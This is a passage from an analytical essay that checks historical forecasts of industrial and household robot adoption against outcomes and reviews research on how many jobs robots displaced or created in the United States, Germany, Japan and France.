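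The ratios for these later forecasts are close to 1, but the market reached the forecast levels years late. It first passed 600,000 installations in 2025, four years after the IFR had expected. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) forecast 583,520 for 2022, which was only 6 percent too high, but the market did not reach that level until 2025 either. The same forecast was much further off for 2020, when it implied about 470,000 installations and the actual figure was about 385,000. Installations then rose by more than a third in 2021, which brought the market most of the way back to the forecast path.

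### Did the forecasters beat the naive rules?

Over three or four years, the official forecasts of robot installations were more accurate than a rule that assumed no change. The 11 forecasts had an average error of 19 percent, compared with 31 percent for the no-change rule, which was closer only for 2002. This is a weak test, though, because the market grew in most years, so any forecast of some growth would usually have beaten the rule.

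The same-growth rule did much worse. It assumes that every slump or rebound will continue, so in 2011, just after sales had doubled, it would have given a forecast of about 2 million robots for 2014. It did better than the IFR only in the 2019 forecast and equally well in the 2014 forecast.

A fairer comparison is with a forecast that repeats the average growth of the previous five years, which smooths out single jumps. This method would have been closer than the official forecast in four of the 11 cases (1999, 2005, 2012 and 2013). But it would have been more than 50 percent too high in both 2018 and 2019, because it extended the growth of the 2010s at the same rate. Its average error is also 31 percent. The IFR raised its growth rates during the boom too, but by less, which explains most of its advantage.

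The eleven forecasts provide perhaps four or five independent tests, because their periods overlap. The boom of the mid-2010s, for example, made four of them wrong in the same direction.

The IFR also forecasts the current year. It publishes these forecasts in late summer or autumn, when robot makers already know their orders for the first months of the year, so the forecasts should be much more accurate than those for later years.

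| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Ratio for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 181,000 | 159,346 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 2013 | 162,000 | 178,132 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2014 | 200,000 | 220,571 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 2016 | 290,000 | about 300,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 2019 | 420,870 | about 380,000 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 542,076 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2025 | 575,000 | just over 600,000 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

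The IFR's forecasts were off by 7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for assuming no change from the previous year. They were clearly better than that assumption in three of the seven years (2014, 2016 and 2025) and worse in 2012, when the IFR predicted at the end of August that sales would grow by 9 percent and they fell by 4 percent. The most accurate forecast was for 2024. Müller (2024), in *World Robotics 2024*, expected installations to "trend sideways" at 541,000, which was within 0.2 percent of the actual figure. But installations in 2023 had been 541,302, so this forecast was nearly the same as assuming no change.

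Müller was less sure about 2025 and wrote that events in the second quarter, when the United States raised tariffs, made reliable forecasting difficult. The forecast of 575,000 was about 4 percent too low, and almost all of the increase over 2024 came from China.

The IFR's newest forecast, from September 2026, is for 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That implies growth of about 7.6 percent a year from 2025, nearly the rate that UNECE and the IFR forecast in 2002. The IFR sees no sign that long-term growth is ending and gives no range. Past forecasts for this horizon were between 0.64 and 1.41 times actual installations, which would put the 2029 figure between about 570,000 and 1.26 million. Forecasts of growth over three or four years have usually been right about the direction, but a slump in 2029 could leave installations below their present level.

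### A robot in every home

UNECE and the IFR also forecast sales of household robots, but without the decades of sales figures and the established makers they could consult for factory robots. When they first gave a figure for robot vacuum cleaners, in 1999, none were on sale. They thought close to half a million might be sold by the end of 2002. In 2000, they suggested that sales might exceed a quarter of a million by 2003 if the price was right.

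The first vacuum robots went on sale only at the end of 2001. By the end of 2003 about 610,000 household robots were in use, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and the rest lawn mowers. The 1999 forecast was about a year early, and the more cautious forecast was less than half the actual number.

This success seems to have encouraged the best-known forecast. In October 2004 UNECE and the IFR predicted that households would add more than 4 million robots between 2004 and 2007. *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (UN News, 2004) reported the forecast from a Geneva conference called "A Robot in Every Home?".

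Households bought about 550,000 robots in 2004. To reach the 4 million forecast for 2004 to 2007, sales would have had to average about 1.15 million a year over the next three years, more than twice the 2004 figure. In 2005 UNECE and the IFR issued a new forecast of 4.5 million household robots for 2005 to 2008. Later industry counts put total sales at a little over 3 million by the end of 2007, so households had bought between 2.5 and 3 million since 2003. The 2004 forecast was therefore about one and a half times actual sales, which probably reached 4 million a year or two late. If sales had stayed at the 2004 level, the four-year total would have been 2.2 million, closer to the actual total than the forecast was.

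UNECE warned that many makers of service robots had not supplied figures, so true sales were probably higher than its counts. The forecast may have been a little more accurate than its ratio suggests. Household robot sales kept rising, and the forecast was certainly more accurate than most American factory robot forecasts of the early 1980s, which also extended a few years of rapid growth from a small base.

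Forecasts for professional service robots, such as underwater and surgical machines, did worse. In 2004 UNECE and the IFR expected buyers to add 54,000 of them over four years, or 13,500 a year. The stock grew by only about 4,000 in 2004, from 21,000 to 25,000. Sales in 2011 were still only 15,776, not far above the yearly average expected for the mid-2000s.

The forecasters explained slow adoption in factories better than slow adoption in homes. The 2004 survey, as reprinted by New Atlas, said companies did not rush to buy such profitable machines because a robot is not something to buy "over the counter", since the buyer needs technical staff and a thorough understanding of its own production process. Households have no technical staff, so a home robot has to work straight out of the box. Vacuum robots could do that because floors are flat and a missed patch does little harm.

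In 1999, UNECE and the IFR thought that within ten to fifteen years household robots might be spreading the way personal computers and mobile phones had. They imagined a single machine that could empty the dishwasher, put the china in the cupboard, lay the table and take out the garbage. They argued that people with high incomes would pay to save time on chores, which is reasonable, but this assumed that the robot could do them. In 2026, the robots that households own in large numbers still mostly vacuum floors or cut grass.

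## Which countries, industries and tasks robots went to

A forecast of the total number of robots is little help in predicting whose work they will do. Hunt and Hunt wrote partly for Michigan officials who were planning training courses and needed to know whether robots would weld, paint or assemble, and in which industries. General Motors gave the most detailed answer.

### General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots

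In April 1982 General Motors displayed a plan to increase its robots from 302 in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. Hunt and Hunt reprinted the plan's numbers for each task.

| Task | 1980 | Plan for 1985 | Plan for 1990 | Share of 1990 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 138 | 1,700 | 2,700 | 19% |
| Painting | 47 | 650 | 1,500 | 11% |
| Assembly | 17 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 36% |
| Loading machines | 68 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 29% |
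| Moving parts | 32 | 250 | 800 | 6% |
| Total | 302 | 5,000 | 14,000 | |

General Motors aimed to have nearly twice as many assembly robots as welding robots by 1990. It expected to have little welding left to automate by then, and planned to add only 200 welding robots between 1988 and 1990. Ralph Behler, who ran its robotics program, gave the same outlook in *Assembly and machine loading will dominate General Motors robotics programme* (1981), and said research was then concentrating on sensing. About three-quarters of the assembly robots were due after 1985, and Hunt and Hunt concluded that these depended on better technology, a reorganized factory floor, or both.

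There seems to be no published count of the robots General Motors had in 1990, so an exact forecast ratio can't be calculated for its plan. A rough upper limit for the end of 1986 is about 10,000 robots, which assumes that the company took 40 percent of the robots delivered from 1983 to 1986, its market share by Tech Monitor's estimate, and kept the 1,758 it had in April 1982. That would have put it well ahead of its plan. But the 40 percent probably refers to spending, and car makers' welding and painting robots cost more than the average machine, so the real number was probably lower.

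In November 1986, General Motors was delaying, shrinking or canceling key projects and planned to close 11 factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Its new plants also had far fewer robots than the plan required. The showpiece at Hamtramck, in Detroit, opened with 260, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008), and 14,000 robots would have filled 54 plants like it. The company therefore probably missed its target, but perhaps by a smaller margin than the national forecasts were off.

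General Motors' planned mix of tasks was probably further from what happened. By Tani's count, American robot makers shipped twice as many robots for welding as for assembly in 1984 and 1985. Imports may have narrowed the gap, since 55 percent of the robots Japan exported were for assembly, but many of those probably went to electronics factories. The best comparison is with Japanese car makers, who were years ahead. Between 1982 and 1985 about two-thirds of the robots they bought were for welding and only 14 percent were for assembly, while General Motors planned to reach 36 percent for assembly by 1990.

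General Motors' later plants had many robots, but mostly in the body shop. When its Lansing Grand River plant opened in 2002, 338 welding robots made 2,163 welds on each vehicle. At Spring Hill, Tennessee, where it began building Saturn cars in 1990, workers did more than half of the assembly operations while standing on slow-moving platforms that carried them along with the car.

### Inside the automated plants

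General Motors' Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with robots and 50 driverless carts. Lean Blog (2016) retells a story from *Comeback*, a book about the Detroit car makers, in which Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, warned the company that it was putting untested automation and a new workforce into a new plant at the same time. The carts then wandered off course, and painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. A 1997 student project at the University of Texas at Austin, citing press reports, found that the plant was still running at half capacity a year after it opened.

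Saginaw Vanguard, a $52 million plant in Michigan that made axles for front-wheel-drive cars, was a more careful experiment. It had more than 50 robots and 42 hourly workers over two shifts, and a third shift was meant to run unstaffed. In tests in 1987, the plant switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes. Machining went well, but when *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) described the plant, the assembly area was barely starting up and the automatic system for collecting each axle's parts did not yet exist. Vanguard never reached its goal of running without people, and General Motors closed it in August 1992.

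GM's losses on robots are easy to exaggerate. Its finance chief, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, put spending on the car business from 1980 to 1986 at $45 billion. Lean Blog gives $90 billion over ten years and describes it as money spent chasing automation. But at the prices Tanner and Adolfson collected, 14,000 robots would have cost between $1.8 billion and $2.9 billion, including installation. Most of the money must have gone on things like buildings, new models and other machinery.

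The Tuck case study's comparison of output per worker also needs care, because a company that buys more of its parts from suppliers needs fewer employees for each car, and General Motors made more than two-thirds of its own parts. In 1986 General Motors made 11.7 cars per employee, against 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. The trend over time is better evidence. Lieberman and Dhawan, two UCLA researchers cited in the case study, found that the productivity of General Motors' plants fell between 1984 and 1991, when the new equipment should have been raising it.

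Other factories hesitated to buy robots because the machines had not met General Motors' expectations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Be Best Persons for Job* (1991). Managers at GMFanuc, the robot maker that General Motors part-owned, told the newspaper that their hardest task was overcoming the industry's bad image. In 2003, a General Motors executive said the company had spent the 1980s "counting robots" before realizing that people made the difference (quoted in Hamilton's *Rosie the Robot*, 2018).

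### Which industries bought robots

The 1982 Delphi survey by Smith and Wilson covered the whole American market. Its panel estimated that car makers received 23 percent of robot shipments in 1982 and expected almost the same share in 1985. The panel expected the share going to "light manufacturing", which the survey did not define, to fall from 33 to 25 percent over the same period. It expected the foundries' share to fall from 20 to 11 percent and the share of unnamed "other" industries to rise from 2 to 25 percent.

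| | Car industry | Electrical and electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi forecast, US shipments in 1985 | 23% | 8% |
| US robots in use, mid-1980s | nearly half | |
| US installations, 2025 | 36% | 8% |
| Japan, robots in use, 1985 | 24% | 34% |
| World installations, 2024 | 23% | 24% |
| China installations, 2025 | 22% | 27% |

The panel's forecast for cars was wrong mainly because it underestimated the share of robots that car makers already had. They had 50 to 60 percent of the country's robots, and General Motors alone probably had a larger share of the robot market than the panel gave the whole industry. Most of the panelists were robot users who knew their own factories but had no particular way to know who else was buying robots.

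The panelists' figure for foundries, a fifth of the market, looks even worse. Of the 12,330 robots that American makers shipped in 1984 and 1985, only 32 were for foundry work, forging or heat treatment. Foundries also used robots to load machines, which the makers counted separately, but those robots could hardly have made up the difference. The figure for light manufacturing cannot be scored because nobody knows what the panelists included in it.

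The panel was right that robots would spread beyond cars, but this took much longer than three years. GMFanuc's sales outside the car industry rose from 10–15 percent of its total to 40 percent by 1991, according to the Associated Press. One of its robots sprayed more than 200 pairs of new blue jeans an hour with chemicals to make them look worn, and others welded chairs. The split between car makers and other buyers around 2005 is uncertain because suppliers had only just begun to report their customers' industries consistently. In 2025 car makers still bought 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in the United States, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Electronics, metal and machinery, and food companies bought about 3,000 each, according to The Robot Report.

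Electronics companies buy more robots than any other industry worldwide. According to the IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), they installed 128,899 of the 542,076 robots installed in 2024, slightly more than the car industry's 126,088. Tani suggested in 1987 that robots spread in two stages, first to welding in car plants and about five years later to assembly in electronics. But Tani also noted that electronics already had over 30 percent of Japan's robots before 1980, which did not fit this pattern. The pattern also failed to hold in the United States, where electronics companies still buy only 8 percent of new robots. Much of the world's electronics manufacturing moved to Asia, which forecasts based on a country's existing industries could not take into account.

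### Why assembly and small firms came late

Assembly was harder than welding for robots that could not sense where a part was. It was easiest for Japanese electronics companies, which made huge numbers of identical products from small, standard parts, and 82.5 percent of their robots did assembly. In Britain, West Germany and Italy, where car makers were the main buyers, only 9 to 12 percent of robots did assembly.

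General Motors did better in predicting that handling work would grow. By 2000, moving and loading material was the largest use of robots in the United States, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robots Take Over Automotive Plant Floors* (2001). Assembly was growing strongly, but from a smaller base. Like an assembly robot, a robot that loads a machine has to find and grip parts, but it doesn't have to fit them together.

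Short production runs are a separate obstacle, because much of the cost of installing a robot is specific to one job. In Tanner and Adolfson's machine-loading example, $70,000 of the $125,000 total went on things other than the robot, including design, grippers, conveyors, training and $10,000 of lost production during start-up. If none of that $70,000 could be reused, it would add 7 cents to the cost of each part in a run of a million and $35 in a run of 2,000.

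Falling robot prices were a poor basis for expecting small companies to adopt robots, because the robot was often less than half the cost of an installation. GMFanuc's chief executive said in 1991 that robots cost between a third and half of what they had in 1982. But halving the robot's price would cut the total cost by only 22 percent in the machine-loading example, and by 17 percent in a welding line where the system cost about three times as much as its robots. The general manager of GMFanuc's California branch said that the robot was sometimes only a tenth of the cost, in which case halving its price would save 5 percent.

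Tani (1987), in *Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots*, compared robot use in large and small Japanese firms. Firms with fewer than 300 workers employed about 70 percent of Japan's factory workers but had only 20 percent of its robots, so they had a tenth as many robots per worker as large firms. This estimate assumes that small firms bought no robots in 1977 and that their share of purchases then rose steadily. If their share had been constant, they would have had about 18 percent as many robots per worker as large firms.

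Tani thought small firms had lower robot density mainly because they paid lower wages, and that the extra cost of running robots on a small scale mattered less. Workshops with four to nine people paid less than 58 percent of the wages in large plants. With the strong wage effect in Tani's cost model, wages at 58 percent of the large-plant level would reduce robot density to 15 percent of that in large plants. With the weaker response to price that Adachi and colleagues found, the same wage gap would reduce it only to 43 percent. Most small firms also paid better than these workshops, so wages probably explain only part of the gap in robot density. Costs that don't shrink with firm size, such as engineers and installation, may explain much of the rest.

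### Japan's lead over other rich countries

Tani estimated that five other large industrial economies were 4.4 to 7.8 years behind Japan in adopting robots, though the detailed results give 4.3 to 7.5 years. The United States was closest, followed by West Germany, Italy, France and Britain.

These lags were a poor guide to how robots would spread. The American forecast had failed by 1990, and even in 2000 the United States had only about 64 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers (about 110,000 robots for 17 million workers). Japan had reached 75 per 10,000 in 1985. The order of the countries was also wrong, since by 1991 both Germany and Italy had more robots per production worker than the United States.

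The other countries eventually narrowed the gap because Japan's growth stopped. The IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) reports that Germany had 449 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024 and Japan had 446. The Robot Report gives 307 for the United States. South Korea, which Tani's comparison did not include, had 1,220. American factories bought more robots than Japanese factories did in 2025, 38,500 against 36,219, but only after Japan's purchases had fallen by 19 percent in a year.

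The usual explanation for Japan's lead is that workers there were scarce and expensive. A Commerce Department analyst told the Associated Press in 1991 that this was why robots had caught on faster in Japan and Germany. Scarcity probably mattered, but high wages alone do not explain the ranking, because the United States had the highest wages in Tani's study and few robots. The effect of labor scarcity is also hard to separate from that of other differences, such as Japan's large electronics industry.

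The age of the plants is a weaker explanation, at least for the disappointing results. Hamtramck was new, so its robots did not have to work around old machinery, and it still did badly. General Motors put almost the same number of robots, 250, into Buick City, a group of old factories in Flint, Michigan, some of which dated from the company's early days. It also copied Toyota's small inventories and just-in-time parts deliveries there. *GM's Plants*, another page of the student project, quotes company executives who put Buick City 30 percent ahead of a conventional plant in efficiency. The executives had an interest in praising the plant, but it later won a leading quality award that they did not control.

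A factory in Fremont, California, gives better evidence about management. Under General Motors it had the highest assembly costs of any of the company's plants. In 1983 Toyota and General Motors made it a joint venture called NUMMI, with Toyota managers and mostly the plant's former workers. Toyota cut the many narrow job categories to two and kept the technology fairly simple. By 1986 it had the best productivity and quality of any General Motors plant in the country, and within five years it was as efficient as Toyota's factories in Japan.

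This is good evidence that management affects productivity, but it is weaker evidence about how many robots a country buys. NUMMI succeeded with little automation, and a former president of Ford, quoted in the Tuck case study, noted that Toyota was less automated than Nissan but more successful. Management probably affected American purchases indirectly, because badly run projects at the largest buyer discouraged other buyers.

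### China

Most forecasters in the 1980s left China out entirely. Hogge and Cutchin's count of the world's robots excluded Communist countries, and Tani compared eight market economies that had more than 90 percent of the robots in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The American forecasters discussed Japan as the country to catch up with. It is less clear how much attention the yearbooks of the 1990s gave China, but when UNECE and the IFR cut their world forecast in 1999, the slump in Asian sales was in Japan and South Korea.

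Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the IFR. They had about 2 million robots in use at the end of 2024, more than four times as many as Japan. The 2025 figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) imply that in 2024 China accounted for about 64 percent of the robots installed in the electronics industry worldwide and about 45 percent of those installed in the car industry.

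Leaving China out was reasonable in 1985, when it had low wages, few robots and a small car industry. A model like Tani's, in which robots spread where wages are high, would also have predicted little demand there. The biggest change was the growth of manufacturing, as China became the main producer of many goods that robots help to make. Its wages also rose. Forecasting robots in China therefore required predicting where the world's factories would be.

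Whether China now has many robots per manufacturing worker depends on how statisticians count those workers. The IFR's 2025 yearbook gives 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, third in the world. The Robot Report, citing newer figures, gives 166, below the 2024 world average of 177. China has about 2 million robots, so the higher density implies 36 million manufacturing workers and the lower one 122 million, and most of the difference probably comes from the count of workers. If the lower density is right, China has roughly as many robots as its wages would suggest, but if the higher one is right, it is a large exception to the idea that high wages lead to more robots.

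Chinese demand was already pushing world robot installations above the IFR's forecasts in the early 2010s, so the boom can't have started with the national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits that strategy for China's success, and it may have helped, but labor shortages are a more plausible reason for continued growth. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

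If the world installs 806,000 robots in 2029, as the IFR forecasts, that growth rate implies that China will still buy between 53 and 64 percent of them. The last country in a comparable position was Japan, which had 64 percent of the robots outside the Communist countries in 1982 but bought 6 percent of new robots in 2025.

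## How many jobs each robot would take

Forecasting job losses requires knowing how many people each robot replaces, as well as how many robots there will be. In the early 1980s forecasters had only a few thousand American robots to learn from, and their estimates ranged from 100,000 jobs lost by 1990 to more than 10 million.

The estimates differ partly because early forecasters mostly estimated gross displacement, the number of jobs whose work robots take over, while economists have since tried to measure the net effect on employment. Gross displacement is not the same as the number of people who lose their jobs, because a company can move a welder to other work or leave the post empty when the welder retires. The net effect also counts the jobs that robots add, for example in companies that sell more because their prices have fallen, and the jobs that disappear when laid-off workers spend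 less.

### What robots could do in principle

Ayres and Miller's survey of 16 companies produced the largest estimates with a clear method. The companies gave a percentage for each occupation, first for the robots then on sale and then for a coming generation with simple sight or touch. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, turned the answers into jobs in two steps:

1. Nine occupations in metalworking employed nearly 3 million people. Existing robots could do the work of nearly half a million of them, and robots with sensors the work of about 1 million.
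2. Manufacturing as a whole had about 8 million operatives (semi-skilled production workers). Extending the survey results to them gave the published totals of 1 million and 3 million jobs.

The companies' answers varied widely. For operators of numerically controlled machines, their answers for existing robots ranged from 10 to 90 percent and averaged 20. For painters, they ranged from 30 to 100 percent and averaged 44. Sixteen answers that vary this much are a weak basis for an estimate about 8 million people.

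A year later, *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources* (Ayres and Miller, 1982) raised the totals to 1.5 million and 4 million, mostly by adding skilled metalworkers and laborers, which brought the group to 10.4 million. It also moved up the date by which robots might replace almost all operatives, from 2025 to "2010 or so", although both papers used the same survey.

Neither date held up. In 2024 American factories had 307 robots per 10,000 workers, or roughly 390,000 robots. If each did the work of two people, they had replaced about 800,000 workers, fewer than Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1981 could replace. Ayres and Miller said the change would take at least 20 years, but more than 40 have passed, and today's robots are far better. Their survey covered whether a robot could do a job but not whether buying one would be profitable, and in many factories it still isn't.

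### Millions of jobs by 1990

Other forecasters gave much earlier dates. Pat Choate, an American economist, warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them by the late 1980s. That was at least half of American manufacturing workers, who numbered about 20 million in 1980. Choate blamed foreign competition as well as robots, and Hunt and Hunt complained that the study gave no figure for the jobs robots would take. At two jobs per robot, replacing 10 million workers would have required 5 million robots, as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

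Another forecast, attributed to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, was that up to 4 million jobs would be lost by 1990. It is unclear how the firm reached this figure. Ayres and Miller's theoretical figure for robots with sensors was also 4 million, but over at least 20 years rather than less than ten.

### Multiplying robots by jobs

Hunt and Hunt used a simpler method, which anyone could check:

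jobs displaced = robots in use × workers replaced per shift × shifts per day

Hunt and Hunt assumed that each robot would replace one worker per shift, because robots were no faster than people and the robot users and makers they interviewed agreed on that figure. John Behuniak, a manager at General Electric, had also warned companies that robots usually replace people one for one. Tanner and Adolfson estimated that each robot in car plants replaced 0.9 workers at the time and would replace 1.2 by 1990. Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts, because a robot that worked only one shift rarely paid for itself and most American factories did not run three.

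Each robot would therefore displace two jobs, so 50,000 to 100,000 robots would displace 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990. About a quarter of those jobs would be in the car industry, where robots would take 15 to 20 percent of the welding jobs and 27 to 37 percent of the painting jobs.

The method slightly overstates displacement because some robots replace other machines rather than people. Car plants also kept one or two spare robots at the end of a welding line in case another broke down. Hunt and Hunt knew about both problems but still thought two jobs per robot was the best approximation.

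The same calculation gives 74,000 jobs for the 37,000 robots the country actually had. The job forecast was therefore 1.4 to 2.7 times too high, as far off as the robot forecast, since the multiplier is the same. Using Tanner and Adolfson's figures instead of one worker per shift gives 67,000 to 89,000 jobs. Nobody counted the jobs at the time, so the 74,000 estimate depends on the multiplier being right.

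An observer could easily blame robots for job losses that had other causes. The American car industry lost 288,000 jobs between 1978 and May 1982, as employment fell from about 1,005,000 to 717,000. The whole country had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, which at two jobs each had displaced about 14,000 people in all industries. The recession and imported cars explain much more of the loss.

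Hunt and Hunt did not expect many layoffs, because enough workers left factories every year for companies to shrink without firing anyone. Ayres and Miller were more worried, citing government figures that seemed to show only 1 to 3 percent of metalworkers leaving their employers for reasons other than layoffs. But those were monthly rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the yearly share was more like 12 to 36 percent. Hunt and Hunt forecast that robots would take only about 1 percent of the car industry's semi-skilled and unskilled jobs each year. They thought the burden would fall on young and less educated people, who would find that factories were no longer hiring.

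### The jobs robots would create

Hunt and Hunt also forecast that robots would create 32,000 to 64,000 American jobs by 1990. They started from projected sales of 14,175 to 28,350 robots that year. Robot makers sold a little over $90,000 of robots per employee. At about $70,000 per robot, that was 1.3 robots per employee, which Hunt and Hunt assumed would rise to 1.6. They added 0.93 jobs at parts suppliers for every job at a robot maker. Their maintenance figures work out to one technician for every five robots.

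The table applies the same ratios to the actual numbers, using 37,000 robots in use and sales of 3,000 to 5,000 in 1990. The figure for making robots is an actual count for 1989.

| Type of work | Forecast for 1990 | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Making robots | 8,700–17,400 | 1,345 |
| Supplying parts | 8,100–16,200 | about 1,250 |
| Designing and installing robot systems | 5,300–10,600 | 1,100–1,900 |
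| Maintaining robots in factories | 10,000–20,000 | about 7,400 |
| Total | 32,000–64,000 | 11,000–12,000 |

The count comes from the U.S. Commerce Department, which found that the surviving American robot companies had 1,440 employees in 1985 and 1,345 in 1989. It leaves out suppliers, installers and factory technicians, so we can compare it only with the first row of the table. But it probably covers most of the robot makers, because these companies had sales of about $139 million in 1989 (about $103,000 per employee), close to the $150.6 million of robots made in the country that year. The forecast for robot makers was therefore at least six times too high.

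Two forecasting errors compounded each other. Factories bought far fewer robots than Hunt and Hunt expected, and most of those were imported. Hunt and Hunt had assumed that imports and exports would roughly balance, though they warned that this might not happen. By 1989 imports made up at least 63 percent of the American market.

The recalculated figures therefore give about one new job for every six displaced, compared with the roughly one for every three that they forecast. Most of the new jobs depend on how many robots are sold in a year, whereas displacement depends on how many are in use. When sales collapsed after 1986, jobs making and installing robots were lost too, but the robots already in factories kept working.

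The more exciting forecasts were much further off. Cetron and O'Toole expected 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, about 200 times the recalculated number. *Newsweek*'s figure of 800,000 robot builders was almost 600 times the number of people at the surviving companies, and more than the whole car industry employed in 1982.

Hunt and Hunt were right about the kinds of jobs robots would create and eliminate. They expected most of the new jobs to require technical training, with engineers and technicians filling more than half, and the lost jobs to be semi-skilled or unskilled. In 1989 only 19 percent of the robot companies' employees were production workers, and the companies were shedding them faster than other staff.

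### Measuring the effect in American towns

There were too few robots and too little data for these forecasters to measure a robot's effect on employment. The best-known measurement came decades later, when *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007.

Nobody records how many robots each commuting zone has, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it from the mix of industries there. If car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers nationwide and no other industry added any, an area where a tenth of the workers make cars would have an exposure of five robots per thousand workers, and an area with no car plants would have zero. The actual calculation covered 19 industries.

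An American industry in trouble might buy robots and lose jobs for the same reason, so simply comparing robot adoption with job losses could mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of American adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using robots. They controlled for Chinese imports and the decline of routine work, and checked that the more exposed areas had not already been doing worse before 1990.

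Adding one robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that added none. The United States added about 120,000 robots over the period, or about one per thousand workers. A nationwide fall of 0.39 points would mean about 756,000 fewer jobs, or about six per robot.

The estimate of six jobs lost per robot, compared with Hunt and Hunt's two, includes people who never worked near a robot. Factory workers who lose their jobs spend less, which eliminates jobs in shops, construction and personal services. About 36 percent of the local losses were in manufacturing, or a little over two jobs per robot, which is close to Hunt and Hunt's multiplier. The match is partly coincidental, because the later figure also reflects any factory jobs that robots saved or added.

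The effect on the whole country was probably smaller, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and the profits from robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total, with wages 0.42 percent lower. This estimate is less certain than the local one because comparing areas cannot reveal a benefit they all share, so it depends on an economic model. The model assumes, for example, that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and cuts costs by 30 percent. Reasonable changes to these assumptions did not alter the result much.

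The estimates also changed as the research went on. An earlier version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) put the fall in the share of people with a job at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. In the final version, extending the data to 2014 reduced the estimated local loss from six jobs per robot to four and the national loss from 3.3 to about 2.3, but increased the estimated fall in wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower wages may have brought some of the jobs back.

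The robot counts are a weak point too. American figures by industry start only in 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to estimate growth over 14 years. If robots spread differently in the 1990s, the estimate of jobs lost per robot would change. Companies also tend to install robots together with conveyors and other new machinery, which may have caused some of the six job losses attributed to each robot.

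### Germany: factory jobs lost, service jobs gained

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. It found no effect on total employment, even though Germany has many more robots per worker than the United States. Manufacturing lost jobs, but services gained about as many, mainly in companies that work for other businesses.

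The German estimate of the total effect is not very precise. The version with the most controls implies that each robot added 0.7 jobs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about three jobs to a gain of about four. This conflicts with the American local estimate of six jobs lost per robot, but it does not rule out a loss of one or two.

*German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) estimated that, in manufacturing alone, each robot took two jobs, or about 275,000 over the twenty years. The final version put the displacement at about half the size of the American effect. Both figures are of the same order as Hunt and Hunt's estimate of two.

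Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers, which the American study could not do. People who already worked in the robot-using plants became more likely to stay there, often in a better job. The losses fell on young people, who started their careers in services because the factories were hiring less. Hunt and Hunt had feared this for American newcomers in 1983. However, young Germans in these districts also became more likely to go to university.

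The average effect on earnings in Germany was close to zero, but workers who stayed with their employer earned more, while those who had to leave earned less and did not easily recover. Displacement was concentrated where unions were weak. Unions that protect existing workers may push companies to retrain them, which would explain part of the difference from the United States. Germany's large export industries may explain another part, because they could sell the extra output abroad.

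### Comparing countries and companies

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour of work and lowered prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. In *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, a summary for general readers, they add that wages rose and that middle-skilled workers may also be at risk.

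This method compares industries that buy many robots with industries that buy few. It doesn't count the jobs lost when a shop near a shrinking car plant closes, or those gained when a service company opens nearby. Its finding of no significant change in total employment is therefore compatible with the local losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found, particularly since it averages over 17 countries with different labor markets.

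Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots led Japanese industries to employ more people, the opposite of the American result. They looked at the effect of lower robot prices, while the American study measured the effect of the spread of robots. Lower prices cut production costs for companies that already use robots, which can then sell more and hire. Japanese car and electronics companies also sold a large part of their output abroad, so some of the jobs lost to their growth may have been in other countries.

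Company-level studies usually find that robot buyers do well. Acemoglu, Restrepo and the economist Claire Lelarge examined 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but those companies had about a fifth of the jobs. The economists found that the buyers became more productive but that employment in their industries as a whole fell.

Robots can add jobs at the companies that buy them while reducing jobs across the industry. Suppose a company with robots adds 10 workers because it has won customers from a rival, and the rival cuts 15. A comparison of the two companies will show that the robot buyer did better by 25 jobs, although the industry has lost five. Studies of companies can show who gains from robots, but they cannot give the total effect unless they also count the rivals' losses.

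### After the financial crisis

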